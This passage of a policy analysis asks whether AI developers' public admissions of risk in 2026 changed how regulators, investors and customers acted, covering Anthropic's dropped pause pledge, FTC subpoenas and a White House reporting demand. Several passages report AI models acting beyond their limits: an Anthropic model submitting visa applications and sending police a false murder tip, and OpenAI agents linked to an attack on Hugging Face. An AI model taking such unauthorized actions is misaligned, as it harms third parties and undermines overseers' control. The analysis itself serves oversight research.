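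The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, welcomed the reports but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

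Kaplan explains why a company might break a promise to stop unilaterally, but not how a Risk Report makes up for the broken promise. A report slows developers down only if a regulator, a customer or a competitor acts on it. Anthropic's best reply is that a pledge it would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, so the public is better off knowing where the company stands. That is a fair point about honesty, but making it means conceding that the pledge was a weaker safeguard than it had appeared.

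Dropping the pledge may also have a legal advantage, because a looser framework contains fewer promises that Anthropic could be sued for breaking. There is no evidence that this motivated Anthropic.

Mythos 5 could have been an early test of the new policy, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher weapons threshold, so it did not have to decide whether to stop. Hindustan Times reported that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. This promise sounds like the old pledge but sets no threshold that an outsider could check.

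Version 3.0 is the clearest case of disclosure replacing a commitment. It is weaker evidence that disclosure reduced the pressure on Anthropic, because the company gave competition as its reason and might have dropped the pledge even if it had not offered reports.

### Regulators ask for more

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

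Anthropic made its October admission ten days later, when it told the government about the visa applications that one of its models had submitted. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The White House's Super Intelligence Force replied the same day that reporting and remedying such incidents "is not optional" for any AI company. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the group did not explain how it would enforce this. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the statement was the group's first "action". The admission led to a new demand on every developer, though the demand may not have legal force.

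*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the two companies amid scrutiny of incidents they had not previously disclosed. On 14 October, the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that it also plans to make executives testify.

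The request for marketing material fits the agency's powers, which cover unfair and deceptive conduct. It is hard to accuse a company of deceiving customers about a danger it has plainly disclosed. A developer may therefore be less exposed to action by this regulator if it admits that its model is dangerous than if it reassures customers. On the day of the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

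Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. Neither he nor the federal agencies appear to have cited a company's openness as a reason to hold back.

### Investors and customers were not deterred

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its 93 pages of risk factors, and the company's value reached about $2 trillion on the first day of trading. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other technology companies invested a further $26 billion through a private placement. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors' main worry about AI was whether the enormous spending on infrastructure would pay off. Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments.

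Despite the strong debut, the shares might have sold for even more without the warnings. Investors had also heard Anthropic talk about catastrophe for years, so they may have learned little from the prospectus. One analyst thought some buyers simply did not want to miss a rare opportunity.

Even investors who believe every warning have limited reason to demand more safety, because they cannot lose more than they paid. If there were a 5% chance of a disaster that destroyed Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, and did $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, shareholders' expected loss would be $75 billion (5% of $1.5 trillion). The expected loss to everyone else would be $500 billion, which need not affect the share price.

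Customers kept buying too. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. But The Korea Times suggests that public alarm about AI, and opposition to data centers, helped the Democrats in the November elections. Voters were reacting to much more than developers' admissions, however.

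### Other reasons for inaction

Competition could explain why developers release models after admitting serious risks. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and charged developers 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that had disclosed no risks would have faced the same competition. But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same market.

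Federal policy could explain why regulators did not demand a halt. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down. An agency that answers to him had reason not to block a model, whether or not its developer had been frank about the risks.

Officials may also have lacked the power to act. The FDA must approve drugs before they are sold, but no US agency has to approve an AI model before its release. The export controls on Fable 5 show that the government can take a model off the market within days, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls them an escalation. But the order covered only foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The same controls might therefore not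 stop the next release.

Under each of these explanations, regulators would do little whether or not a developer admitted a risk. The best way to test the hypothesis against them would be to compare two developers with similar models and similar problems, only one of which had been open about its problems. The cases here include no such pair.

### Was it the admission or the incident?

A developer usually learns about a danger before it tells anyone, and may take precautions because of what it knows. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August and published it the next day, so the dates cannot show whether publication affected what work it paused. The reason for the two-week training pause is even harder to establish. On 18 August OpenAI linked its slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the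 attack. It specifically linked one measure, monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, to the early August finding, but it may have taken that measure because of the test results rather than because it had made them public.

Outsiders' reactions are a better test, because outsiders can only respond to what they know. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report, so there would have been an outcry even if OpenAI had said nothing. By contrast, Anthropic's model submitted the visa applications in May and August, and the White House responded only in October, on the day Anthropic disclosed them. That admission clearly brought on the pressure, although officials were reacting to what the model had done and to the delay in reporting it.

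The warnings about biological weapons and Astra's chain of thought did not follow any known accident, so they are the clearest examples of an admission on its own. They also drew the weakest official response. Frankness may have calmed regulators, but it is at least as likely that regulators seldom act on a danger until something has gone wrong. The mining companies whose safety improved after disclosure were also reporting violations and deaths that had already happened.
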